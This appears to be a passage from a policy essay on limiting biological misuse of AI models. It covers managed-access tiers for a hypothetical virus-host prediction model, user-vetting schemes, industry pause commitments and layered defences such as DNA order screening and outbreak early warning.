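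Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate covers general ability, and the gap in dangerous biological capabilities may differ. If it is similar, restricting a closed model gives defenders months rather than years. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies' safeguards may become obsolete when other developers train equally capable models without them.

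Delaying release of the weights by a few months can be useful if people use the time to improve defences. A developer with a borderline model could first offer it as a hosted service, let outside testers and the companies that screen DNA orders work with it, and publish the weights later if nobody finds anything worse. Otherwise, the developer could keep the model hosted. Scientists could not then run it privately or change it freely, but they could still use it.

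Developers may also be able to make the open version less capable. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which should be harder to undo than refusal training, though the Forum cautions that a model may still infer dangerous knowledge from harmless material. Removing knowledge after training is a weaker safeguard, because users can often restore it with modest effort. In either case, the developer should repeat the worst-case test before releasing the model.

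### A university's virus model

Suppose the hypothetical university team from the earlier review has now trained its model for predicting which animals a virus can infect, and it works as well as the reviewers feared. Carter and Butchello's framework, which NTI published, offers a way to decide who should have access to the model. They sort biological tools into four risk levels and set looser rules for using a tool through a hosted service than for downloading it.

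| Risk level | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The host might identify a legitimate user by checking an email address and a link to a relevant institution. If the user must also show a reason, the host might make a video call or check an identity card, and look for publications or other signs that the person is part of the scientific community. For a specific project, it would ask for something like grant documents, or contact a colleague who knows about the plans.

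The team's virus model probably belongs at level 4. Carter and Butchello's example for that level is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory measurements of what different variants do. The team's model has similar data, and some of its viruses infect people.

The team should refuse all downloads in this case, although the framework would let a few users download the model. The veterinary agency needs only the predictions, and a single careless user could make the model public. Even if the licence forbade sharing, the team couldn't recover a copy once it had been shared.

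The team can still publish much of its work, including the code. Other scientists can use the code to judge much of the method, but they can't reproduce the model from it without the partner laboratory's unpublished measurements. The team therefore has to guard those measurements as carefully as the weights.

Hosting the model also lets the team watch for unusual use, and simply counting submissions can help. If the agency normally checks 200 wildlife samples a month and one account suddenly submits 50,000 altered versions of a virus that infects people, someone should call the account's owner before sending any results.

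Someone has to pay for managed access after the grant ends. Carter and Butchello say that even simple registration can be hard to maintain at institutions with little money or high staff turnover, and that stricter checks need continuing support. They want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. If a funder requires managed access but pays only for training the model, the most important part of the work is left unfunded.

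If nobody will pay for hosting, the team should withhold the model and send its predictions directly to the agency. If the university can't keep the weights secure either, deleting them is sensible, because an abandoned copy on an old server is useless and could do a lot of harm. The university's review board should make these decisions with the funder, since the researchers have years of work at stake.

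### Who counts as a legitimate user?

Carter and Butchello expect whoever provides the tool to check its users. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, would give most of that work to the users' employers. They borrow the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to confirm who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. Their scheme has three tiers:

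- **Institutions:** a university or other research body confirms a scientist's identity and purpose and vouches for them. The host decides which institutions to trust, and is stricter with riskier models.
- **Outputs:** software compares the model's designs with known pathogens and harmful functions.
- **Behaviour:** the host looks for patterns over time that don't match the scientist's stated purpose.

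A vaccine researcher whose designs resemble influenza proteins would set off an alert, but a reviewer would see the reason and let the work continue. The same designs would lead to a closer investigation if the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. People would decide whether to suspend a user, and an institution that vouched carelessly for a user could lose access too.

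An employer usually knows a scientist better than a distant company does, but it may be a poor judge of its own projects. Some of the work in Anthropic's report had state support, and an institution running a dangerous programme would vouch for its staff. Feldman and colleagues would exclude people and organisations on government sanctions lists and let hosts decide which other institutions to trust. The host therefore still has to judge the institution's aims, which is the hardest judgement to make.

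Some companies also make agreements with whole organisations. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the British government has committed £100 million to a new independent non-profit, which will use frontier models to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic will each contribute £100 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind will provide access to Gemini and help from its biosecurity experts. Such agreements quickly get powerful models to people working on defences, and a company has to vet one organisation instead of hundreds of scientists. But they also let companies choose which defenders to help.

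Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, wants to limit the most capable biological tools to trusted researchers. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he argues that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons and that their researchers shouldn't have these models. A scientist at a new institute in a poor country might reasonably worry about who decides which researchers are trusted.

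Carter and Butchello accept that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards rich, established institutions and against those in the Global South. A veterinary laboratory near the start of an outbreak may need the virus model more urgently than anyone, yet be little known and have few publications. Feldman and colleagues suggest that researchers without a suitable employer find an institution to sponsor them, and that small companies pay an outside body to vet them. But a sponsor could be a scientific rival, and the poorest applicants would struggle most to pay the fee.

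Hosted services can make access fairer for scientists who lack a powerful computer or programming skill, since open weights are of little use to them. A free online tool with sensible checks may therefore reach more people than an unrestricted download. Hosts could also accept other evidence, such as a reference from a health ministry, and have a second person review every refusal. If they published their refusal rates by type of institution, everyone could see whether they were rejecting, say, 3% of applicants from large universities but 30% from small institutes.

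Better checks won't help scientists in countries that a company excludes completely. Most of the 35 or so research efforts that Anthropic found were ordinary science, so a ban on whole countries blocks a lot of harmless work along with the dangerous kind. A company may still think the ban is worthwhile, but it should consider the harmless research it would block.

### Do promises to stop bind anyone?

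A developer is most tempted to break a promise to delay or withhold a model when its rivals are close behind, because that is when it has the most to lose by keeping the promise. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. The company removed that pledge in February 2026, and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

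Anthropic's main reason was that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe. The careful developers would also lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

For biological misuse, this argument is strongest when a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. An attacker needs only one model, so a pause by the more careful company would protect few people. But a pause by a company that is well ahead would deny attackers a capability they couldn't get elsewhere, and that company also has less to lose by waiting. An exception for companies with a clear lead therefore makes sense, but it may rarely apply, because leading companies are often so close together that each could honestly say that stopping alone would be pointless.

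A company can also rewrite its own promise, as Anthropic did, so outsiders have to rely on the company's wish to protect its reputation. Anthropic still promises specific safeguards for models that cross its biological thresholds, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. But Anthropic decided when its promise applied, and OpenAI decided when its pause should end.

A stronger promise requires an outside body that can enforce it. Harvard's Belfer Center says the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring reviews before release or stopping a deployment. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results.

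Anthropic also told CNN in September 2026 that it wanted the industry to find a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models, as Scripps News reported. The agreement would have to be lawful because competition authorities may object when rivals agree to delay their products, and verifiable because no company will hold back for long if it suspects the others are cheating.

Companies could start by agreeing not to publish the weights of any model that exceeds a shared threshold for biological capability. This agreement would be narrower than a pause in training and much easier to check, because training happens out of sight. Published weights are visible to everyone, and outsiders can use them to test the model. The agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join, but neither would a voluntary pause.

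### Protections outside the model

Some dangerous models will probably become public anyway, through a mistake, a theft or a decision in another country. RAND (2026) therefore proposes nine measures that cover all the steps leading to an attack. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through managed access and safeguards for open-source models. A fourth expands checks on biological materials and the people who buy them. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments. The other three aim to deter attackers through early warning of outbreaks, better ways to trace an attack to its source and a rapid response.

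Different measures suit different attackers. Cutting off materials or information may be enough to stop a person acting alone with little money or training. A state programme can often get round such barriers, but it may give up if it expects others to identify it as the attacker or contain the disease quickly.

RAND planned for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In an October interview with RAND (2026), Guerra put confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, and ten times that is about 70 million. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which was natural, killed a comparable number, an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

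Several imperfect measures can together stop nearly all attempts. If three measures each stop 70% of attempts and fail independently, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of attempts get past all three. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that the measures must not share a weakness. If a chatbot's filter and a DNA seller's software both relied on the same list of known pathogens, both would miss a new pathogen, and the second check would add very little.

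Screening DNA orders is especially important because it applies whichever model an attacker used. The US government's 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders and customers. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise the framework and add ways to enforce it. But the Belfer Center notes that the federal frameworks don't bind every private seller, so someone spending their own money can look for one with weak checks. It calls for mandatory reporting and better checks on customers and sequences. A rule for all sellers would close more of this gap than another condition on research grants.

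The Microsoft team's tests showed that DNA sellers' software can miss redesigned sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also warns against relying on fixed lists. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends also checking the digital records that accompany a design before anyone makes the DNA. A hosted model could produce these records automatically. Honest scientists who use open models might not have them, so sellers would need another way to check their orders.

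Early warning and rapid response matter most when nobody can recall the model or block the DNA order. If cases of a disease double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means catching it at one-sixteenth as many cases. That would help just as much with a natural outbreak, so spending on early warning and rapid response would be worthwhile even if the sceptics are right about AI. RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build and that several will lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.
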